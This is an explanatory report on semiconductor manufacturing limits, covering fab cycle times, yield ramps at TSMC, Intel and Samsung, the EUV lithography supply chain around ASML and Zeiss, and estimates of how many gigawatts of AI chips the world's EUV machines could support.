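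A long cycle time also means that a fab holds many unfinished wafers. By Little's law, the number of wafers in a line equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time they stay, so a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of 3.5 months holds 70,000. If an early step goes wrong and nobody notices until the final test, all 70,000 may be faulty. Fabs inspect wafers throughout the process to catch faults sooner, but every inspection adds time and needs a tool. The long cycle time also delays any increase in output, since a fab that starts more wafers on 1 January ships the extra ones in mid-April.

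Longer cycle times don't necessarily reduce a fab's output, although SEMI argues that they reduce the number of wafers the same tools can process. Under Little's law, if wafers merely wait longer, the fab can still deliver as many each month by keeping more of them in process. Output falls only if each wafer needs more time on the tools that limit the line, which could well happen with more complex processes.

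### Why wafers wait

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. A common rule of thumb is that a wafer takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long in a busy fab as it would in an empty one.

Wafers queue because they arrive unevenly at tools that run close to their limits. In the simplest model, wafers arrive at a single tool at random, and processing times also vary at random. If the tool is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait is u/(1−u) times the average processing time. This factor is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% therefore produces 19% more wafers but makes the average wait almost five times as long.

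Waits in real fabs are shorter than this because several tools usually share a queue and their processing times vary less. Waits still rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

During the ramp, customers want as many wafers as possible, and idle tools that cost millions of dollars each are hard to justify. But a full line slows every experiment, which delays the yield improvements that would produce more chips from the same wafers. When yield is low, it can be better to start fewer wafers and learn faster.

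A small increase in speed can therefore cut waiting time substantially at a busy tool, but it does little at one with plenty of spare capacity. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that links AI use in fab operations to a 3 to 5% rise in equipment throughput in selected applications. If a tool is busy 95% of the time, a 4% gain in speed lowers its utilisation to about 91% and the waiting factor from 19 to about 11, as long as the fab starts no extra wafers.

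### Recent ramps

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's Arizona business, said that the early yield at its fab there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues advise caution about this figure because the process was already mature and most early products in Arizona were small. The dies for AMD and Apple were roughly 1 square centimetre, while TSMC's fabs in Tainan were making Nvidia processors of almost 8 square centimetres.

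Die size alone could explain a yield gap much larger than four points. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre at both sites, the yield formula gives 90% for the smaller dies and 45% for the larger ones. Cassidy did refer to comparable fabs, and may have compared similar products. The result shows that TSMC can copy a mature process to the United States without losing yield, but it is weak evidence that Arizona is better than Taiwan.

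Intel's 18A process, introduced in 2025, started more slowly because Intel was still developing it when Fab 52 in Arizona opened. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called the fab "fully operational" in October 2025. But the Tom's Hardware article *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind* reported that yields were still too low for Intel to expand 18A capacity quickly, and that Intel didn't expect them to reach the industry's usual level until 2027.

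The ramp sped up in 2026. *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026) reported that 18A output rose by more than 50% in the second quarter and was about 25% above target. The cost of the main version of Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had solved a problem with yields varying from wafer to wafer, and that production had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month at its two sites.

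By November the yield was 70%, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). But *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that Tan did not explain what the 70% measured. It could be the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests, the share that also meet their speed and power targets, or the share that Intel can sell.

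The figure is also a poor guide to how well 18A would suit a large AI processor. For a die of 1 square centimetre, a 70% yield corresponds to about 0.36 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that density, only about 6% of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no fatal defects, although spare blocks would make some of the others usable.

Estimates of Samsung's 2 nm yield range from below 40% to 60%. Notebookcheck's *Samsung's latest report reveals 2 nm chips hit 60% yields* gives 50 to 60%, up from earlier estimates of about 30%. The investment firm KeyBank put the yield below 40%, according to Wccftech's *Samsung 2nm GAA yields less than 40 percent, claims investment firm*. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* reported a yield of about 55%, too low for Samsung to make a profit on the process. None of these figures comes with a die size, so they can't be compared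 directly with Intel's 70%.

Samsung plans to start up its new fab in Taylor, Texas, with a newer version of its 2 nm process that is not yet mature. Construction stalled in 2024 and 2025, and reports at the time blamed yield problems and a lack of customers. Samsung began moving tools into the fab in April 2026 and aims for trial production by the end of the year, mass production in 2027 and eventually about 50,000 wafer starts a month. The fab's main product, Tesla's AI6 processor, has reportedly slipped by about six months because a trial run on Samsung's 2 nm line was delayed, and volume production may not begin until late 2027.

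| Process and fab | Tools move in | Trial wafers | Volume production | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 4 nm, first Arizona fab | December 2022 | April 2024 | Late 2024 | About 4 points above Taiwan (October 2024) |
| Intel 18A, mainly Fab 52 in Arizona | No date | No date | Late 2025 | 70% (November 2026) |
| Samsung 2 nm, Taylor | April 2026 | Planned by end of 2026 | Planned for 2027 | None yet; about 55% for Samsung's 2 nm process (August 2026) |

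Before volume production of a new process, chipmakers often begin with risk production, making small numbers of wafers on an ordinary production line to find remaining problems. Intel plans to start risk production of 14A, its next major process, in the second half of 2027 and to ramp up volume in 2028. Even on that schedule, 14A would add little to the chip supply before 2028.

### Skilled staff

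Installing and tuning tools requires experienced workers. TSMC postponed production in Arizona partly because it could not find enough of them there, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). The fab's good early yield suggests that the shortage delayed its start more than it harmed its operation.

Companies can send experienced staff from older fabs, but the supply is limited. About 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, where the company has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 universities to train new engineers. After rumours in 2025 that TSMC might build a fab in the United Arab Emirates, Patel and colleagues argued that the project could have affected Arizona, because both would have needed the same Taiwanese engineers.

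Samsung's trained workers are closer to its new site in Taylor. Its older operation in nearby Austin cut its chip workforce by 32% in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Austin chip workforce shrinks 32% as Taylor 2nm fab nears opening*). Some of the workers who left Austin could help start up Taylor, if Samsung has moved them there or can rehire them.

The evidence for a shortage of skilled workers comes mostly from single projects, and it is stronger for installation than for daily operation. The clearest risk is that several companies start up fabs at the same time, because their own experts would have to cover more sites and the companies would compete for the tool suppliers' engineers. According to Moor Insights & Strategy, the same construction firms and specialised crews build both fabs and data centres, so chipmakers already compete with data centres for builders.

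## Why can EUV lithography machines not be built faster?

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, can build about 65 standard ones in 2026 and plans for about 30% more in 2027, which will still leave some orders unfilled (ASML, 2026). Output rises slowly because the German optics company Zeiss needs many months to make each set of mirrors, and because many other parts also come from a single supplier. Both problems arise because EUV light is hard to produce and even harder to steer.

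### Why fine lines need short wavelengths

Light spreads as it passes the edges of a pattern, so no optical system can print details much smaller than the wavelength it uses. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

CD = k1 × λ / NA

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, explains the terms. CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and grows with the width of the cone of light they accept. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as mask design and resist behaviour. For dense parallel lines, CD is half the distance from one line to the next, and k1 can't fall below 0.25.

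The highest-resolution DUV machines use 193 nm light and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. EUV optics have a much lower NA, but the wavelength of EUV light is 14 times shorter, so EUV machines can still print smaller features.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | CD at k1 = 0.3 | CD at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV with water layer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
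| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

LaPedus gives a resolution of 8 nm for High-NA, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.33.

The closest wires on a 5 nm chip are 36 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. A DUV machine can't print them in one exposure. It can print them in several, using masks that each carry every second or fourth line, but each extra exposure needs its own processing steps and has to line up with the others. A low-NA EUV machine prints the same pattern in one exposure.

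A higher NA also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth shrinks with the square of the NA, so it is 2.8 times smaller in a High-NA machine than in a low-NA one. The wafer therefore has to be flatter and the resist thinner.

### From a tin droplet to a printed wafer

No lamp gives off enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machine makes its light from tin. A nozzle fires droplets of molten tin, thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber about 50,000 times a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror called the collector gathers and sends on. The explosions also scatter tin, and hydrogen flowing through the chamber keeps most of it off the collector.

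Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. Trumpf, a German machine maker, supplies the laser. heise online's *Lithography systems* names Trumpf and Zeiss as the suppliers ASML most visibly depends on to raise output.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines keep the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors where DUV machines use lenses. An ordinary mirror would reflect almost none of the EUV light that hits it head-on, so Zeiss coats each mirror with about 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, half the light's wavelength, so the faint reflections from all the boundaries add up.

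Even a very good mirror of this kind absorbs about 30% of the light, and the losses multiply. If the light reflects off ten mirrors and the mask on its way from the source to the wafer, and each reflects 70%, only about 2% arrives (0.7¹¹). If every surface reflected 71% instead, 17% more light would reach the wafer, so small flaws in the coatings can add up to a large loss of light.

The mirrors also need an extremely accurate shape, because a bump much smaller than a nanometre can blur the image. Zeiss measures each High-NA mirror several times during production with a 150-ton device in a vacuum chamber five metres wide and ten metres long. A High-NA mirror is about twice as large as its predecessors and ten times as heavy. A High-NA machine's projection optics, the mirrors that shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer, have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about twelve tons, according to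 Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*.

The mask is another multilayer mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. The machine lights only a narrow strip of it at a time and moves the mask and the wafer in step so that the strip sweeps across one field. Low-NA optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer. ASML's current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, exposes up to 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. A wafer has about 80 fields, so each field takes about a fifth of a second, including the time to stop and turn around.

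ASML's site in Wilton, Connecticut, makes modules for the mask stage, and its Berlin site makes the tables that hold the wafers. The motors that drive the stages need strong magnets. In 2025, China restricted exports of some of the rare earths used in magnets, but ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers.

Before exposing a wafer, the machine must measure exactly where the earlier layers lie. With wires about 18 nm wide, an error of a few nanometres can make a wire miss its contact in the layer below. The machine has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Sensors locate marks that earlier steps left on the wafer and map its height. Software then calculates how the wafer has stretched or warped during processing and corrects the position of each field. After exposure, a separate inspection tool measures the remaining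 error and sends back corrections for later wafers.

This accuracy depends on all the modules together. A stage that vibrates slightly too much can spoil the image even if the mirrors are perfect, so engineers have to tune the complete machine after testing each module.

| Module | Maker | Where | Main obstacle to faster expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer, owned by ASML | San Diego | Laser from one supplier, Trumpf |
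| Mirrors | Zeiss | Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany | Months of polishing, coating and measuring |
| Mask-stage modules | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut | Specialised parts and staff |
| Wafer tables | ASML | Berlin | Specialised parts and staff |
| Complete machine | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands | Time for assembly and testing; scarce engineers |

### What holds back production

ASML's annual report states that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can produce. Zeiss can build the optical columns only in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). *ASML is the Next Bottle Neck in Chip Manufacturing* (2022) reports that making the optics for one machine takes more than 12 months. Zeiss needs a cleanroom, polishing and measuring equipment, and trained staff before that work can start.

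The wait is much longer if Zeiss has to put up a building first. In May 2022, the company broke ground on an expansion in Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work (Zeiss, 2026). The first staff moved into an office building there more than four years later, in July 2026, and the other buildings will open in stages. Zeiss is also building a new factory in Wetzlar.

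Zeiss has held ASML back twice before, according to *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026). Chipmakers ordered more machines than Zeiss could supply with mirrors when EUV first became ready for volume production, and again during the pandemic chip boom. A Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that the company can meet demand this time and could expand further.

It is unclear whether Zeiss is the tightest limit in late 2026. ASML's statement comes from a list of risks it must disclose to investors, and it covers DUV machines as well as EUV. The Zeiss executive had an incentive to reassure customers. Neither company has published how many sets of EUV optics Zeiss can make in a year. ASML probably would not have announced 30% more machines for 2027 without Zeiss's agreement, so the uncertainty is mostly about 2028 and later.

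Other parts could cause delays too. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and their parts make up roughly 80% of the machine's bill of materials. Many suppliers have no competitor, because the parts are so specialised and the volumes so small that ASML can't justify paying for a second source. A company that makes one part for each low-NA machine delivers only five or six a month. Raising output by 30% means 20 more parts a year, but even that may require another expensive production machine and people who know how to run it. Shortages of raw materials and cyberattacks have disrupted some of ASML's suppliers, and waiting times for components have lengthened as the machines have become more complex.

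ASML also finds it hard to hire engineers, because those with the right expertise rarely come from other industries. The company trains its own, and each new generation of machine takes longer to learn. Its suppliers have the same problem. But a larger staff would not automatically work faster. ASML employs more than 44,000 people, and its engineers have complained that slow internal procedures kept them from their work. In January 2026 the company announced a reorganisation that could cut a net 1,700 positions, mostly in management, while adding engineering jobs.

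ASML then takes every machine apart for shipping and rebuilds it in the customer's fab, so much of the final assembly and testing happens twice. ASML has begun to send some machines by sea instead of air, which adds a risk of delay or damage.

This stage may be the easiest to speed up. Van Gerven reports that ASML is shortening lead times by changing its tests, and Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company needs no new cleanroom space for its planned growth. If the assembly bays are full, making 30% more machines on the same floor requires each machine to spend about 23% less time there (1/1.3 = 0.77). But a shorter test in Veldhoven saves the chipmaker time only if it doesn't leave more faults to fix in the fab.

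### How ASML's plans changed in 2026

ASML revised its targets for low-NA machines several times within the year. In April it was aiming for 60 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, according to ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* (2026). In July it raised the 2026 target to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027, and began looking into a further 30% for 2028. It announced the same percentages for its most advanced DUV machines, starting from about 130 in 2026.

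By September ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, according to JPMorgan analysts cited in Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. Two increases of 30% would give about that many.

| Date of plan | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 60 | 80 | No figure |
| July 2026 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
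| October 2026 | No new figure | About 85, short of demand | More than 110 under study; about 110 would fall short of demand |

In April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means", as Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters reported. He considered late delivery the biggest threat to ASML's position, because customers would then look for alternatives. But when ASML reported its results in October, Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase.

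ASML did not give the size of the shortfall. LaPedus cites a TD Cowen estimate for one customer, TSMC, which wants about 45 EUV machines in 2027 but could get 38 of the 88 ASML delivers. That would be about 16% fewer than it wants. The estimate dates from July, before ASML's customers raised their forecasts again.

The gap was much wider in the pandemic boom, when ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). In response, ASML raised its target for 2025 from about 70 EUV machines a year to 90. It expected to ship 55 in 2022, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML looking to squeeze even more systems from supply chain*. In 2026 it will ship about 65, fewer than the 70 or so it originally planned for 2025.

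Van Gerven describes the expansion as capacity that ASML could activate when customers needed it, so the company did not necessarily fail to build it. Much of the present increase draws on that capacity, which makes growth of 30% in a single year more believable, even though output rose only 18% over the previous four years. This also explains why ASML is cautious about building far ahead of orders. Its annual report warns that unused capacity would raise costs and could turn investments into losses.

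Longer commitments from customers reduce that risk. Some customers now want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). This gives ASML and its suppliers a reason to invest in buildings as well as faster work. ASML began construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. If that project moves at the pace of Zeiss's in Oberkochen, its first buildings will open around 2030, too late for the shortage that ASML predicts for 2027 and 2028.

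### More wafers from each machine

Chipmakers can also expose more wafers if each machine runs faster. The NXE:3800E exposes 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model, the NXE:3600D. (Fouquet puts the new rate at 230 in an interview in the same annual report.) At these rates, the 65 machines of 2026 can expose about 60% more wafers than the 55 that ASML expected to ship in 2022, although there are only 18% more machines.

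A stronger light source is one way to increase the number of wafers a machine processes per hour, because more light shortens each exposure. It doesn't shorten the moves and measurements between exposures, which take up the rest of the machine's time on a wafer.

If the resist needs 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer, with an area of 707 square centimetres, needs about 21 joules. If 3 watts reach the wafer, exposure takes 7 seconds. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds, so the other 9 seconds go into moving and measuring. Doubling the light would cut exposure to 3.5 seconds but raise the rate by only 27%, to about 280 wafers an hour, unless ASML also made the stages faster.

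Chipmakers may also prefer to use extra light to improve the quality of the printed lines. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and their random arrival can leave a line ragged or broken. A higher dose evens out these variations but takes longer to deliver.

ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source in April 2025 and treats it as a step towards faster machines. The demonstration showed that EUV light can be generated at that power. A commercial machine would also have to run at that power around the clock, while its mirrors absorb more heat and more tin has to be kept off the collector.

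Upgrading installed machines adds capacity sooner than building new ones. Making 100 machines 10% faster adds as much capacity as ten new machines, usually without waiting for new projection optics from Zeiss. Demand for such upgrades is strong. In a July results interview, ASML (2026) reported quarterly service and upgrade sales of €2.8 billion, €300 million more than it had expected. These sales rose to €3.3 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq.

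Upgrades also have limits. The fab loses production while engineers upgrade a machine, and the extra exposures help only if the resist-coating, etching and inspection tools can keep up. A machine also doesn't reach its rated speed while it is being serviced or when a layer needs a high dose.

### High-NA enters production

In 2026, Intel became the first company to ship logic chips made in volume with High-NA machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (July 2026) reports that Intel was using the machines in Oregon for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, with yields equal to those from low-NA machines. ASML had expected High-NA to start supporting volume production in 2027.

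Intel can print these layers on either type of machine, so their features must be coarse enough for low-NA, and the processors don't yet benefit from High-NA's finer resolution. For now, Intel gains experience with the new machines and some extra output, since each layer it prints on High-NA frees time on a low-NA machine. Neither company has disclosed how many wafers this involves.

Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC are still evaluating High-NA, according to LaPedus, and TSMC considers it too expensive and unnecessary in the near term. A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, and its latest version exposes 175 wafers an hour. A low-NA machine costs very roughly $220 million and exposes 220 wafers an hour. The purchase price per wafer per hour of capacity is therefore about $2.3 million for High-NA and $1 million for low-NA.

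If only the machine's price is counted, a High-NA exposure pays off only when it replaces three low-NA exposures. Replacing two may be enough if the chipmaker also counts the savings on etching, deposition and inspection it no longer needs. Future nodes with finer wires will have more layers where High-NA pays off.

Large AI processors are too big for the new machines to print in one exposure. To reach the higher NA, Zeiss and ASML designed optics that shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. This halves the field, the area printed in one exposure, to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimetres. A processor of 800 square millimetres would need two exposures joined precisely along a seam. Designers could instead split it into smaller dies, which would need more advanced packaging.

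High-NA machines are unlikely to relieve the shortage of EUV capacity soon. ASML booked revenue for only four of them in 2025, all for customers' research sites. They also need larger and heavier mirrors than low-NA machines, and the same company makes the mirrors for both.

### How long EUV took to mature

Researchers in Japan projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. Chipmakers and research institutes met in Oberkochen in 1995 for a workshop that Zeiss regards as a milestone for EUV in Europe. ASML delivered its first prototypes to two research centres in 2006, introduced the NXE series in 2013 and shipped the first machine for volume production in 2018. Phones with processors made partly by EUV went on sale in 2019, more than 30 years after the first images.

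The light source caused much of the delay. In the early 2010s, sources produced at most a few tens of watts, while chipmakers needed about 250 watts to expose wafers fast enough to be economical. ASML reached that level only around 2017. The optics, masks and resist also had to improve during those years, and weak light made them harder to test in realistic conditions.

High-NA progressed faster than low-NA once the machines reached a customer, because it shares many parts with the earlier series. Intel finished installing the first High-NA machine in 2024 and was shipping chips made with High-NA about two years later, while low-NA took five years to get from the first NXE machines to one fit for volume production. But according to Fouquet, ASML worked on High-NA for almost ten years before the first machine met its full specification at a customer's site. Zeiss cites 25 years of research,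 which must include earlier work on EUV, and about 1,200 partner organisations.

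## How many AI chips can the world's EUV machines support?

If all the EUV machines likely to exist in 2030 made only AI chips, they could produce roughly 200 gigawatts of chips a year, according to an estimate Patel gave in March 2026. For comparison, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the total capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The true ceiling on chip production could be well above or below 200 gigawatts a year, mainly because outsiders can't easily check how fast the machines run in practice or how many will serve AI.

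### From wafers to machines

By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total at about 2 million but doesn't divide the other 900,000 between 5 nm and memory. The website Live in the Future gives 10 to 14 EUV layers for TSMC's 5 nm process. At the midpoint of 12 passes each, the 5 nm wafers need 72,000, which leaves about five passes for each memory wafer.

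Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs for 90% of the year:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

Two million passes therefore take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. The same machines can supply another gigawatt the following year, so the limit depends on all the machines in use, not just the latest deliveries.

Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. In March he expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising gradually to 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips made each year, they could support 200 gigawatts a year.

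### The same sum with ASML's later plans

ASML's July plan has fewer machines in 2026 than Patel expected, but more from 2027. The table below follows that plan up to 2028. ASML has given no figures for 2029 and 2030, so the table keeps deliveries at 110 a year. It also assumes that chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026 and retire none of them, that a gigawatt takes 3.5 machines, and that every machine is used for AI chips. It leaves out High-NA machines, which are still few.

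| Year | Machines delivered | Machines in use at year end | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 315–365 | 90–104 |
| 2027 | 85 | 400–450 | 114–129 |
| 2028 | 110 | 510–560 | 146–160 |
| 2029 | 110 | 620–670 | 177–191 |
| 2030 | 110 | 730–780 | 209–223 |

The new plans raise the 2030 ceiling by only 9 to 23 gigawatts. Even if ASML kept increasing output by 30% a year, to 143 machines in 2029 and 186 in 2030, the ceiling would reach just 240 to 254 gigawatts, because most machines in use in 2030 would date from earlier years.

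ASML's order book makes the deliveries for 2027 and 2028 fairly believable. In July the company had nearly filled its 2027 capacity for low-NA machines and already had a significant number of orders for 2028, according to StatementDog's transcript of its results call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The assumption that chipmakers retire no machines is also reasonable, since ASML reports that about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

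Counting machines at the end of the year gives a higher ceiling because it includes machines that may not be fully installed yet. If the 110 machines delivered in 2030 contribute nothing that year, the ceiling stays at its end-of-2029 level of 177 to 191 gigawatts.

Europe 2031 builds on Patel's work, so its forecast is not an independent check. It adds up several years of production, whereas Patel's ceiling is for a single year. It estimates that with about 700 EUV machines by 2031, the industry could in theory make a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if half of EUV capacity served AI. It forecasts that the world will have only about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

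### How fast the machines really run

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 220 that ASML lists for its current low-NA model. At 220 an hour, with machines still running 90% of the time, a gigawatt of chips would need 1.2 machines, and 700 machines could make enough chips for about 600 gigawatts a year. Patel doesn't explain the figure of 75 in the interview.

Part of the gap probably arises because the catalogue rate assumes a set dose of light and some layers need more. For the High-NA machine, the set dose is 50 millijoules per square centimetre, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

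The dose is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour spends 48 seconds on each. If moving and measuring took 9 of those seconds, as in the earlier example, 39 would be left for exposure. With the same example's 3 watts of light, the dose would be about 165 millijoules per square centimetre, more than three times the dose in the High-NA figure.

Older machines also lower the average, since their catalogue rates are 160 wafers an hour or less. Working machines lose time waiting for wafers, changing masks or exposing test wafers. None of this shows that 75 is the right average. If the average were 100 wafers an hour, still less than half the current catalogue rate, the 2030 ceiling would be about 276 gigawatts.

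The average is also likely to rise, so a rate of 75 may be about right for the machines of early 2026 but is probably too low for 2030. ASML specifies its next low-NA model, the NXE:3800F, at 260 wafers an hour, and expects its 1,000-watt light source to allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Patel left out such improvements "for simplicity's sake". If all 415 machines delivered from 2027 to 2030 were 18% faster in practice, in line with the specified rise from 220 to 260, they would add about 22 gigawatts to the ceiling. Upgrades to older machines would add more.

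### How many passes a gigawatt needs

The wafer counts are also Patel's estimates, and the figure for 3 nm looks high if it covers only AI processors. A wafer holds at most about 80 of the largest dies, and perhaps 50 are usable after losses at the edge and from defects. Nvidia's H100 processor, which has one such die, draws up to 700 watts. Even if cooling and networking used no power, a gigawatt could run only about 1.4 million of these processors, which would take 29,000 wafers.

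Other chips in the same servers probably account for much of the difference, though Rubin's power use and yield may also differ. Patel expects most of Nvidia's CPUs, switches and networking chips to be on 3 nm by the end of 2026. If all the 3 nm chips together needed only 29,000 wafers, the ceiling would rise to about 280 gigawatts.

Yield matters less than the machines' speed. Halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre gives 11% more usable dies in the earlier example of a large die with spare blocks. This would cut the number of 3 nm wafers needed per gigawatt from 55,000 to about 49,500. But it would not change the number of memory wafers, so total EUV passes would fall by only 5%.

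By 2030, many AI chips will also have moved to 2 nm or beyond. If each logic wafer then needs 25 EUV passes and a gigawatt still takes 55,000 logic wafers, the ceiling falls to 182 gigawatts. Total computing power could still rise, because a denser node fits more computing on each wafer.

Each extra EUV pass per memory wafer adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt, or about 0.3 machines. The number of passes per memory wafer is rising. Fouquet said on ASML's July call that memory makers were increasingly replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure because it costs less. Three more passes per memory wafer would lower the ceiling to about 165 gigawatts if the number of wafers stayed the same. But newer memory processes store more data on each wafer, which would offset some of the loss.

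The table changes one input at a time, with the number of machines fixed at 700. Its baseline is 207 gigawatts instead of 200 because it doesn't round the number of machines per gigawatt up to 3.5.

| Change | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (Patel's inputs) | 3.4 | 207 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 2.5 | 276 |
| 220 wafers an hour | 1.2 | 607 |
| 29,000 wafers at 3 nm instead of 55,000 | 2.5 | 280 |
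| 11% more usable dies per 3 nm wafer | 3.2 | 219 |
| 25 passes per 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 3.8 | 182 |
| Three more passes per memory wafer | 4.2 | 165 |
| Half of the machines serve AI | 3.4 | 103 |

Of these inputs, only the catalogue speeds are measured. The delivery figures for 2026 to 2028 are based on ASML's published plans. Patel estimated the number of machines already installed, their real speed, the wafers per gigawatt and the total of 2 million passes. These are informed estimates, since SemiAnalysis tracks fabs and tools closely and sells the data, but outsiders can't check most of them.

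### AI's share of the machines

Patel's 200 gigawatts assumes that no EUV machine makes chips for phones or ordinary computers, and he says this won't happen. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that four large designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, gives about 12% for 2025 and names the four as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The two figures are so similar that they may come from the same data.

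Current production gives a rough check on Patel's ratio. Elon Musk puts the industry's output at about 20 gigawatts a year, according to *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026). At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that output would require 70 machines, about a quarter of those installed at the start of 2026. That fraction is more than twice AI's share of logic wafers in 2025. Growth since then and the EUV passes for memory could explain the difference, but Patel's ratio could also be too high.

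AI's share is likely to grow a lot as its chips move to 3 nm. Nvidia alone will have about 70% or more of 3 nm wafer capacity by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in Patel's interview. AI companies can also afford to outbid other buyers. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at about $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion.

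But TSMC doesn't just sell its wafers to the highest bidder. Patel says it prefers to serve steadier markets first, and would rather make Amazon's Graviton CPUs than its Trainium AI chips. If AI gets half of the EUV machines in 2030, Patel's ceiling falls to about 100 gigawatts a year, and if it gets a quarter, the ceiling is about 50.

### More computing from the same machines

The ceiling in gigawatts depends on how much power each chip draws, so it doesn't directly measure how much computing the machines can support. Suppose the same dies run at half the power and do 70% as much work. A gigawatt then takes twice as many dies and seven EUV machines instead of 3.5, so the ceiling falls from 200 to 100 gigawatts. The machines still make the same number of chips, but total computing falls by 30%, even though computing per watt rises by 40%.

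When EUV machines are the limit, useful work per wafer matters more than useful work per watt. Better designs can raise both. The roughly twentyfold gap Patel reports between Hopper and Blackwell did not require a new process node. Better models also help. Patel says an H100 can produce more and better text with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4.

### What the companies want

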